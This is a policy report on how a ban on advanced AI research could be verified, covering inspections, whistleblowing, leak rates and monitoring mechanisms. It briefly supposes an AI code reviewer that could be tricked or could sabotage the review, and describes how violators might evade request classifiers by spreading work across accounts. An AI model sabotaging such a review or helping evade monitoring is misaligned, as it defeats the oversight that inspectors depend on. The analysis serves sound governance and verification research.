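Research also needs people, and few have the right skills. The draft counts 2,708 named contributors across six leading models. After allowing for companies that publish no such list, it estimates that about 5,000 technical staff work at the top AI companies. Only hundreds of people may be critical to progress. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model.

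Wider definitions of a relevant researcher give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, the relevant chip companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. An intelligence service could plausibly track 5,000 people, but not everyone who has taken a machine learning course.

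Under the draft, each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and inspectors would monitor where former AI researchers work. The paper cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A similar scheme could help AI researchers who lost their jobs to a ban, though governments would have to compete with the salaries a secret project could offer.

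Scher expects a ban to cut the total effort on this research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. He describes the estimate as informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

Even if he is right about the effort, progress might not fall by as much, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Suppose methods now improve threefold a year. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would reduce the improvement to about 1.12-fold a year. The parties could then take 42 years, instead of about four, to lower MIRI's ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. If progress instead depended on the square root of effort, they would have only 13 years.

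The remaining effort might also be concentrated in one place. If one to ten per cent of 5,000 people carried on, that would be 50 to 500 people. For comparison, DeepSeek listed 199 authors on its V3 paper. If most of those who carried on worked for a single government, they could form a very capable laboratory.

### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms in four groups, sorted by what they target. Within each group, he ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

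| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, searches, sting operations | Small projects leave few traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Staff can do forbidden work elsewhere |
| Known chips | 5 | Checks on training methods and on what people ask models to do | Unmonitored chips |
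| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research, and the best algorithms and data, from spreading | Theft, and methods that are already public |

He thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find covert projects. Agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, or pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepts. He also lists lie detection, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

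Declared organisations would include companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which could keep serving their existing models but not do research to improve them. Scher prefers automated monitoring for these companies because it could protect their secrets and cover far more material than people could read. He also lists a mechanism in which several employees sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, which would be cheap but would not stop a competent cheat.

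### Reading the code

In an automated code review, an AI system would read all the code at a declared organisation, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It would report to inspectors only what was relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm in a program. Software companies already use AI to look for bugs and security flaws, so some of the tools exist.

The inspectors would need proof that the reviewing system had read everything. A researcher could write the forbidden part on a personal laptop, so Scher suggests adding secure workplaces where staff can't bring their own devices. The system would also have to be good at reviewing, resist attempts to trick it, and not sabotage the review. Important changes can be very small. RMSNorm, one of Barnett's 36 innovations, leaves out a step from an older calculation, and the system would have to spot an edit like that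 among thousands of routine ones.

### Checking training runs for new methods

Scher especially recommends reviewing training on monitored chips for previously unknown methods. A covert team might develop a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster and then need far more computing power to use it. To get that power, the team would have to submit its code to a large, monitored cluster. If the code contained a new method relevant to advanced AI, inspectors would have evidence of forbidden research even if they had never found the hidden cluster.

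This would make secret research less useful without requiring anyone to detect it directly. It would not help if the research team had a hidden cluster large enough for the final training run. Inspectors would also need a record of what people already knew when the ban began. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a company could claim that a new algorithm was an old one it had never published. To prevent this, companies would have to deposit descriptions of their methods at the start, which would give spies an obvious target.

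Better training data raises a similar problem. Inspectors could limit the share of AI-generated data or the subjects the data covered, but they would first need to confirm which data the developer had used. Scher says the methods for confirming this need more research.

### Monitoring what models are asked to do

A permitted model could help with forbidden research by suggesting ideas or writing code for experiments. Software called a classifier could examine users' requests and the model's answers for signs of this. AI companies already use classifiers to catch requests for help with biological weapons. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to extend them to AI research but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covered everything.

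Suppose people send a billion requests, a thousand of them from one forbidden project, and a classifier flags 99% of the project's requests and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 990 requests from the project and about a million innocent ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. But an innocent customer who sent a thousand requests would receive about one flag, so the project, with 990, would stand out if it used a single account. A careful violator would therefore spread the work over many accounts or disguise it as ordinary programming. An honest researcher in a neighbouring field might also collect many flags.

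Another option is to let chips run only approved models. That would require confidence that those models could not do AI research, which testers can't establish. The chips would also need a reliable way to prove which model they were running. Scher compares this to the software locks on films and music, which have a poor record.

### Registering research in advance

Declared organisations could also submit their research plans before starting work. Hospitals and drug companies already do something similar for studies on people, although Scher expects automated review of AI research to be much faster. Registration would stop some researchers from breaking the rules by accident. It would also make excuses harder, because unregistered work would break a simple rule, whatever the research was about.

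But the officials who read a plan would have to predict what the research might lead to, which is difficult even for the people proposing it. A scientist could also submit an ordinary plan and accidentally discover something forbidden. The draft includes secure channels for reporting such discoveries.

### When AI systems do the research

Many of these mechanisms rely on a project needing human experts. If AI systems could do the research, inspectors would have fewer people to follow or question, and anyone breaking the ban would have fewer people to keep quiet. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect.

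AI agents already do some AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed in October an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

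Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate. In the article, researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

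Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic disclosed in its post on the measurement that it used its models to make the ratings.

An independent test found weaker performance. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training method as good as one that researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time and achieved 15% of the published method's gain. This was an early result based on a single method, but it fits OpenAI's account, in which agents do a growing share of the routine work while people still supply most of the important ideas. A covert project today could probably manage with a smaller team, but it would still need some experts.

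If that changed, unmonitored chips would matter much more. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters became good enough to do research. It needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. At 10% of their peak speed, the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored could produce

16 × 0.1 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 8,000 tokens per second,

enough for 160 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. They would leave no chips free for experiments, so a shortage of compute could still hold the project back. But nobody would have to recruit 160 researchers.

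Automating AI research also has an advantage for inspectors, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. If the models that could do research ran only on monitored chips, inspectors could examine everything they did. Developers would have to keep those models' weights from spreading, and Scher doubts that any company's security could withstand a well-resourced state. It would be safer to agree on a ban before such models existed.

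Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban, since anyone cheating could use them to run AI researchers and test their ideas. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify the restrictions and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. He does not specify exactly which research an agreement would forbid, though that choice strongly affects how easily inspectors could recognise forbidden work.

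### Earlier attempts to restrict knowledge

Advocates of a ban point out that governments have restricted dangerous research before. But in most of their examples, a government was trying to stop knowledge from spreading while its own scientists continued the work. It didn't have to convince a rival that the research had stopped.

Physicists began withholding nuclear research before the American government required them to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard led colleagues to keep back several papers. One contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement incorrectly, turned to heavy water, and never obtained enough of it. But withholding papers can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission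 had disappeared from the journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Inspectors could not rely on this sign under a research ban, because researchers who obeyed the ban would also stop publishing.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if that person was a private citizen. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher observe that no terrorist group is publicly known to have one. Secrecy may have helped keep the weapons from terrorists, but the difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium surely helped more.

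In 1979 the US government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced the article together from unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much the same information. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

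The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors from publishing or even using their inventions. They have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography over the decades. The orders apply to inventors who seek patents, and a covert AI project would have no reason to seek one.

Encryption is the closest parallel to AI because it is also software. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Some programmers got around the rule by printing an encryption program's code in a book and scanning it abroad. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, sued the government. Two courts accepted that his source code was speech, but the appeals court later withdrew its ruling, so that ruling set no binding precedent. The government gradually relaxed the rules, and strong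 encryption is now in almost every phone.

Voluntary limits have a slightly more encouraging record. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as cloning genes from very dangerous organisms. Most of them hoped to resume the work once they knew how to do it safely. AI researchers might accept a similar pause, but probably only if they also feared what their research could do.

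### The line between permitted and forbidden work

The draft's exemption for research on particular applications would have been hard to apply to past research. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. Byte-pair encoding, another of Barnett's examples, splits words into pieces and was adopted to help translate rare words. An official reading a proposal for either project would probably have approved it as work on a useful application.

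Under the proposal, borderline work would be monitored rather than banned, and a Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions about what they may study. The division would have to publish enough detail for scientists to know what to avoid, but anyone planning to violate the ban would learn from the same detail which ideas were worth pursuing.

### Free inquiry

Research restrictions would face serious legal obstacles in the United States. Mark and Scher, who support classifying dangerous AI research, think the First Amendment protects such research in universities and probably in companies too. A ban on publishing it would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In The Progressive's case, the government could point to what hydrogen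 bombs had done in tests. As of September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even one of extinction.

They advise Congress to write the justification for such restraints into the law and support it with hard evidence. The agreement's stated aim is also to restrict as little research as possible. The restrictions could still be unconstitutional, even under a treaty, because treaties can't override the Bill of Rights. If a court struck down the American restrictions, the United States could end up violating the agreement, and China would have a reason to stop complying.

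### Surveillance and repression

The monitoring could be very intrusive. A system that looks for forbidden research has to read a great deal of lawful work, and a classifier on a popular AI service would also read people's questions about their health or marriages. Scher proposes having software do the reading and alert a human only when it finds something suspicious. This would protect most people's privacy from inspectors, provided the software made few mistakes and nobody changed what it was looking for.

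A government could also use the ban against its critics. Scher himself warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could silence a troublesome scientist by accusing them of restricted research, especially if the evidence was too sensitive to discuss in open court. The penalties could be severe, since the drafters suggest that states explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

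They reply that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, international control and transparency would limit abuse. International control is weak protection against abuse, because foreign inspectors would be checking that a country enforced the ban strictly enough and would have little reason to object if it punished too many people.

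## Would insiders and citizens reveal a violation

A hidden team of AI researchers might leave almost nothing for satellites or power meters to detect, but its members would know what they were working on. The people who hired them, sold them chips or guarded the building might know too. Societal verification means relying on such people, and on the public in general, to report violations that inspectors miss.

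The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, gave the idea its best-known form in *Societal Verification* (1993). He argued that instruments and inspectors could verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but not their abolition. Checks that work 90% to 95% of the time are usually good enough for other weapons, but in a disarmed world, a state that had kept even a few nuclear bombs could blackmail everyone else. Sponsors of a superintelligence ban have the same worry about a single missed violation.

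Rotblat wanted the treaty to make reporting a right and a legal duty. Each member state would write the duty into its own law, so that a citizen who told an international agency about a secret weapons project would no longer be committing treason. Others had proposed similar schemes since the 1950s. In 1961 Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved false.

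Rotblat cited a 1958 poll in six countries as evidence that people would report their own governments. At least half of respondents said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. The figure was 84% among scientists and engineers and 69% among everyone else. But saying this to a pollster is easy, all six countries were democracies, and scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the samples. Rotblat also assumed that governments would already trust one another enough to negotiate abolition, a condition that the United States and China hardly meet.

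### What insiders know

A satellite can photograph a large building with a heavy power line, and a meter can show that the chips inside are busy, but an engineer who works there can report that staff are training a forbidden model and that the managers know it is forbidden. The managers' knowledge matters because the offence in ControlAI's draft depends partly on intent, which no sensor can measure. An insider can also lead inspectors to a site they otherwise had no reason to visit.

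Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about each type of violation. If a company lied about a declared training run, its researchers and managers could recognise the lie. If it secretly used part of a declared data centre, the staff who run the machines might notice. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, guards, chip and electricity suppliers, and the accountants who paid them. Sensors are worst at finding this type of violation, but the most people would know about it, at least if the site were large. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, and neither list is likely to include the people who built the data centres.

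Employees can also expose a lie without realising that anyone has broken the rules. Baker and his co-authors suggest showing them the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer might read that a cluster was shut down for repairs in March but remember running jobs on it that month. Even if she thought those jobs were lawful, she has found a contradiction for inspectors to investigate.

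### Biopreparat, Dimona and Natanz

When the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, the Soviet Union was already building a secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat and some American scientists found that plausible. The programme stayed secret until October 1989, more than 14 years into the treaty, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and described it. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

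Israel kept its secret longer, even though the world learned in December 1960 of the reactor at Dimona, which Israel said was for peaceful research. American scientists toured the site several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant that separated plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician there for about nine years, photographed the plant and gave his pictures to the Sunday Times, which published the story on 5 October 1986. Outside experts concluded from his evidence that Israel might have more than 100 warheads. Israeli agents had already kidnapped him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not revealed a violation, and no inspections followed.

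An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, made Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz public at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. Construction had begun only about two years earlier, but Iran had been working on enrichment since the 1980s. The group said it had sources inside the country, but some analysts suspect a foreign intelligence service supplied the information. American agencies may already have known about the site. International inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003 and later found that Iran had concealed earlier nuclear work. Years of sanctions and negotiations followed.

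These cases support Rotblat's claim that insiders can establish what a site is for, even after visitors have failed to. But nobody followed his procedure of reporting to a treaty body. Pasechnik went to a foreign government, Vanunu went to a newspaper, and the original source on Natanz remains uncertain. The delays were also very long compared with a forbidden AI training run, which might finish within weeks.

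### Making it easier to speak

Scher proposes secure reporting channels, some of them anonymous, and rewards modelled on the US Dodd-Frank programme. Under that programme, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The model would suit violations by companies seeking profit. But a state running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the other parties would need to fund the rewards themselves. Scher also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family, since a government could punish relatives who stayed behind.

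Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, because an anonymous website would not protect someone whose government had tampered with their computer or put a camera over their desk. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify the person who had talked. The employer might send impostors, but inspectors could check whether visitors had published relevant work or knew what their supposed jobs required. Employees could describe a suspected violation but would not be allowed to hand over a model or its code.

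Inspectors could also question staff who did not intend to reveal anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview people at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But a potential whistleblower would be afraid to speak in front of an official from that country, so these interviews would work mainly by catching contradictions.

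At least five employees in different divisions would regularly provide the signed statements on Scher's list. He models these on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes American chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts and punishes false statements. Employees who might go to prison for signing a false statement have a reason to ask what their colleagues are doing.

Leaders can also encourage reporting. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter, and their replies filled nearly 700 pages. The order revealed a great deal of misconduct to the agency, but the public learned of it only after a leak to the New York Times the following year.

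### Whistleblower law in late 2026

The United States has no federal law specifically protecting AI workers who report dangers. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to punish staff for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups endorsed the bill, partly because AI companies allegedly use severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage people from speaking. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* tracker, updated in June 2026, showed no action since the bill went to committee in May 2025. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

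Since January 2026, California has given whistleblower protection to employees of leading AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. But the AI Act doesn't apply to systems built solely for military or national security purposes, or to most research before a product reaches the market, so a secret state project would probably be exempt.

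None of these laws would create the right Rotblat wanted. The Senate bill would protect people who warned their employer, Congress or the Justice Department. An American who told a Chinese inspector about a secret laboratory could still face prosecution for giving trade secrets or defence information to a foreign power. A treaty would have to require its members to make such disclosures legal, and a legislature might find that harder to accept than the limits on chips.

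### Letters and resignations

Employees of AI companies have criticised their employers in public. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter warning that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and wrote in the New York Times attacking its advertising plans. Later that month, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

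These people were willing to risk money and careers, which is encouraging. But they were objecting to policies that the public already knew about or could easily discover, and none of them revealed a hidden project to a foreign government. They also live in countries where a critic of an AI company can expect to find another job. Their example is weak evidence of what an engineer would do in a guarded laboratory under a government that treats disclosure as treason.

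### How likely is a leak?

Suppose a project has n insiders, each with the same chance p of revealing it in a given year, and each decides independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of exposing a project within a year, a project with 100 insiders has a 63% chance of exposure in that time, and one with 20 has an 18% chance.

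The 1% is only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the rate from three American scandals: the PRISM internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, the Tuskegee study that left black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. For each scandal he took the number of people who might have known, N, and the years until exposure, t. He assumed that by then the chance of exposure had reached at least one half, which gives

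p ≥ 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

With 30,000 people and six years, PRISM gives 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about one leak per 250,000 people each year. Tuskegee gives almost the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 4,000. The simple formula then gives these chances of exposure within a year:

| Insiders | Rate of 1% | Grimes's highest rate | Grimes's lowest rate |
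|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 22% | 0.4% |

At his highest rate, a project with 100 insiders would take about 28 years to reach an even chance of exposure.

The three rates follow correctly from his inputs, but the paper has other mistakes. It gives both 2,521 and 2,531 as the largest group that could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure, and only 2,521 fits the formula. A more serious error allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall when a group shrank over time, which is impossible. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, and Grimes fixed the equation in a *Correction* that March. His results for groups of constant size, including the rates above, did not change.

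The inputs are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, so his rates may be too high. Grimes also counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, the same method gives a rate 30 times higher. Grimes chose large headcounts to keep his estimate cautious, and he accepted that using exposed cases might introduce a bias. The two errors bias the rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

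Biopreparat suggests the rate can be very low. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed over 30,000 people. Applying Grimes's method to 30,000 people over 14.5 years gives a rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, less than half his lowest rate. But many employees saw only a small part of the work, so the rate among people who understood the programme must have been higher.

Hagen also repeats the philosopher M Dentith's point that the people who exposed these scandals worked nearby and found out about the wrongdoing without having taken part in it. For an AI project, n should therefore include people close enough to notice something odd, such as a colleague whose chips keep disappearing from the accounts.

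### Why insiders are not independent

In the formula, every insider is a separate chance of exposure. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states the assumption that leaks are independent events and that the chance of one doesn't depend on what happened before. But the staff of a secret laboratory have the same employer and are vetted and watched by the same security service, so if one person is too frightened or too loyal to speak, the others probably are too.

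Suppose half of all secret projects are controlled so tightly that nobody talks, and in the other half each person has a 2% yearly chance of talking. The average is still 1%, but a project with 100 insiders now has a 43% chance of exposure in a year, instead of the 63% it would have if every insider had an independent 1% chance of talking. With 1,000 insiders the chance is only 50%, and adding more people would not raise it. Shared circumstances can also make exposure more likely, since a frightening accident might persuade many people to speak at once.

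Even a correct yearly leak rate could be misleading. Ross (2022) points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small group that never needs new members. Hagen adds that a conspiracy can succeed if it stays secret until it achieves its aim. If each insider has a 1% chance per year of exposing a project, 100 insiders have only a 39% chance of exposing one that takes six months. Someone also has to believe the person who talks, and the accused government will deny the claim.

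### Loyalty, closed states and false reports

Rotblat hoped that people would develop a "loyalty to mankind" stronger than their loyalty to their country. Yet he is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, and even he kept its secrets. Researchers in a secret AI project might believe that a rival country was cheating too, and so see silence as patriotic. Their managers could also divide the work so that few people saw all of it, or tell staff that the authorities had approved it.

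A closed state can make speaking even harder. Pasechnik talked after he reached Paris, and a government that learned from his case would not let its key researchers travel. Rotblat admitted that citizens' reporting was generally thought useless in dictatorships, but he argued that a state joining the treaty would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory. If it refused to join, others could treat the refusal as a sign of intent and impose sanctions. That might work against a small country, but it would be much harder against the United States or China, which have most of the chips and could retaliate.

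Rewards and anonymity would also attract false reports. Rotblat worried that a government planning to cheat might deliberately flood the system with them to discredit it. He would have ignored anonymous reports and punished deliberate lies, whereas Scher wants anonymous channels because people in danger may not use any other kind. One compromise would let an anonymous tip justify questions but require supporting evidence before an inspection. Baker and colleagues would pay a reward only after independent confirmation. A source's past success is not enough to confirm a new report. In 2015, the Iranian opposition group said it had found another secret nuclear site, but analysts traced one of its photographs to a company that sold safes.

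A reporting system works only if somebody uses it. If AI systems did the research, people would probably still run the organisation and maintain the data centre. Baker and his co-authors suggest training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it themselves. A government could remove that training from its own copies of these systems, but it would have to ask somebody to do it, and that person could report the request.

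## Would states admit inspectors to their models and data centres

An employee's report of a violation proves little until somebody checks it, which usually means entering the building. Governments have let foreign inspectors into nuclear plants and up to the gates of missile factories, but only under rules that took years to negotiate. An AI developer's premises could be harder to get into, because much of what inspectors would need to see is what rivals would most like to steal.

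### What inspectors would see

| Inspectors would need | To find out | A rival could also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | Whether the hardware matches the register | Where to strike, and how much computing power the country has |
| Usage logs | Whether declared jobs account for the chips' time | When the next model is due, and which sites do military work |
| Code and training data | Whether a run uses forbidden methods | Trade secrets, personal records, perhaps classified material |
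| Model weights | What the model can do | Everything needed to run the model |
| Staff | Whether the records are true | Whom to recruit or threaten |

The greatest risk in admitting inspectors is that someone could steal a model's weights. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copied them would get the result of months of training, while the owner's copy would remain in place.

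*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bars inspectors from carrying data out of a training site, but it requires developers to give the Technical Body a copy of the finished model on request. The Technical Body must share whatever it receives with the United States and China. Read literally, these terms mean that a French company that submitted its model for checking would be giving it to both governments. Negotiators could exempt model weights from the sharing rule, but the United States and China would then have to trust the Technical Body's own tests.

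### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong for less money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom make such agreements because the inspections needed to verify them would also reveal things that help the other side in a war. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting the other side inspect.

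In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period, a secret weapons project has a chance λ of succeeding. If it hasn't succeeded, the watcher has a chance τ of detecting it. The project costs k, and success is worth G more than being punished. The agreement saves both sides a total of S, which the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The first state will comply if

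δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose because the watcher detects the project or the finished weapon reveals it. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. With invented values of δ = 0.9, S = 1, G = 5, k = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the watcher needs at least a 32% chance of detecting the project in each period. If the project could succeed twice as fast, with λ = 0.2, the watcher would need 86%.

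This sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, above which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or start an arms race than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no arrangement of inspections can make an agreement work. If inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, even with a very strong temptation to cheat.

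Iraq is their most troubling case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam's life. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding something, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

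This history is a reason to be wary of treating a refused inspection as proof of guilt. Baker and colleagues mention that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. Without such a rule, a state could hide a violation by refusing to let inspectors in. But under the rule, a government that was protecting a lawful military data centre could be accused of building superintelligence.

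A state may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval powers still managed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. A very large data centre is also hard to hide, but overhead images don't show what its chips are doing.

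MIRI's draft would make the trade-off worse by requiring every state to submit a register of its large chip clusters, with their locations and chip counts, and to update it at least every 90 days. The same agreement would allow members to bomb data centres as a last resort. MIRI considers it an advantage that chips in a few known places are easier to disable, because this would deter cheating. A government that feared an attack would see the register as a list of targets. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had been visiting, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors within weeks. The sites were already well known, and there is no public proof that inspectors supplied the targets, but the episode gives other governments a reason to hesitate before declaring their own sites.

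Coe and Vaynman's theory fits these cases well, although they chose the cases, and earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. The theory also assumes that an inspector with enough access could detect cheating with certainty. That is plausible for counting chips at a known site but false for measuring capability, because an inspector who holds the weights still can't rule out abilities that no test has revealed. A ban that relied on testing models would therefore need the most dangerous kind of access and still leave doubt about what the models could do.

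### Challenge inspections, swabs and factory gates

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members the strongest right of inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and it has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members.

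Rules called managed access let the accused state protect its secrets. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

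Scher points out that no state has ever used the right to a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the suspected site, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody knows whether a great power would open a secret military site to such an inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more practical experience. After its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, it drew up a Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. Under the protocol, inspectors can visit places that are not on the usual list of sites with declared nuclear material, normally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'. They can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work, though the state can limit their access to protect commercial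 secrets. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force. South Korea admitted in 2004, soon after its protocol took effect, that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. But the system depends on states' consent. In 1993 North Korea responded to a demand for a special inspection by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol.

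In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a narrower form of inspection for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but its officials then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms, and the CIA recommended having no inspections. The treaty let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspectors could not go inside the plant, but they could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

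The inspectors stayed for the full 13 years the treaty allowed, but from the gate they could not tell what other factories were making. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

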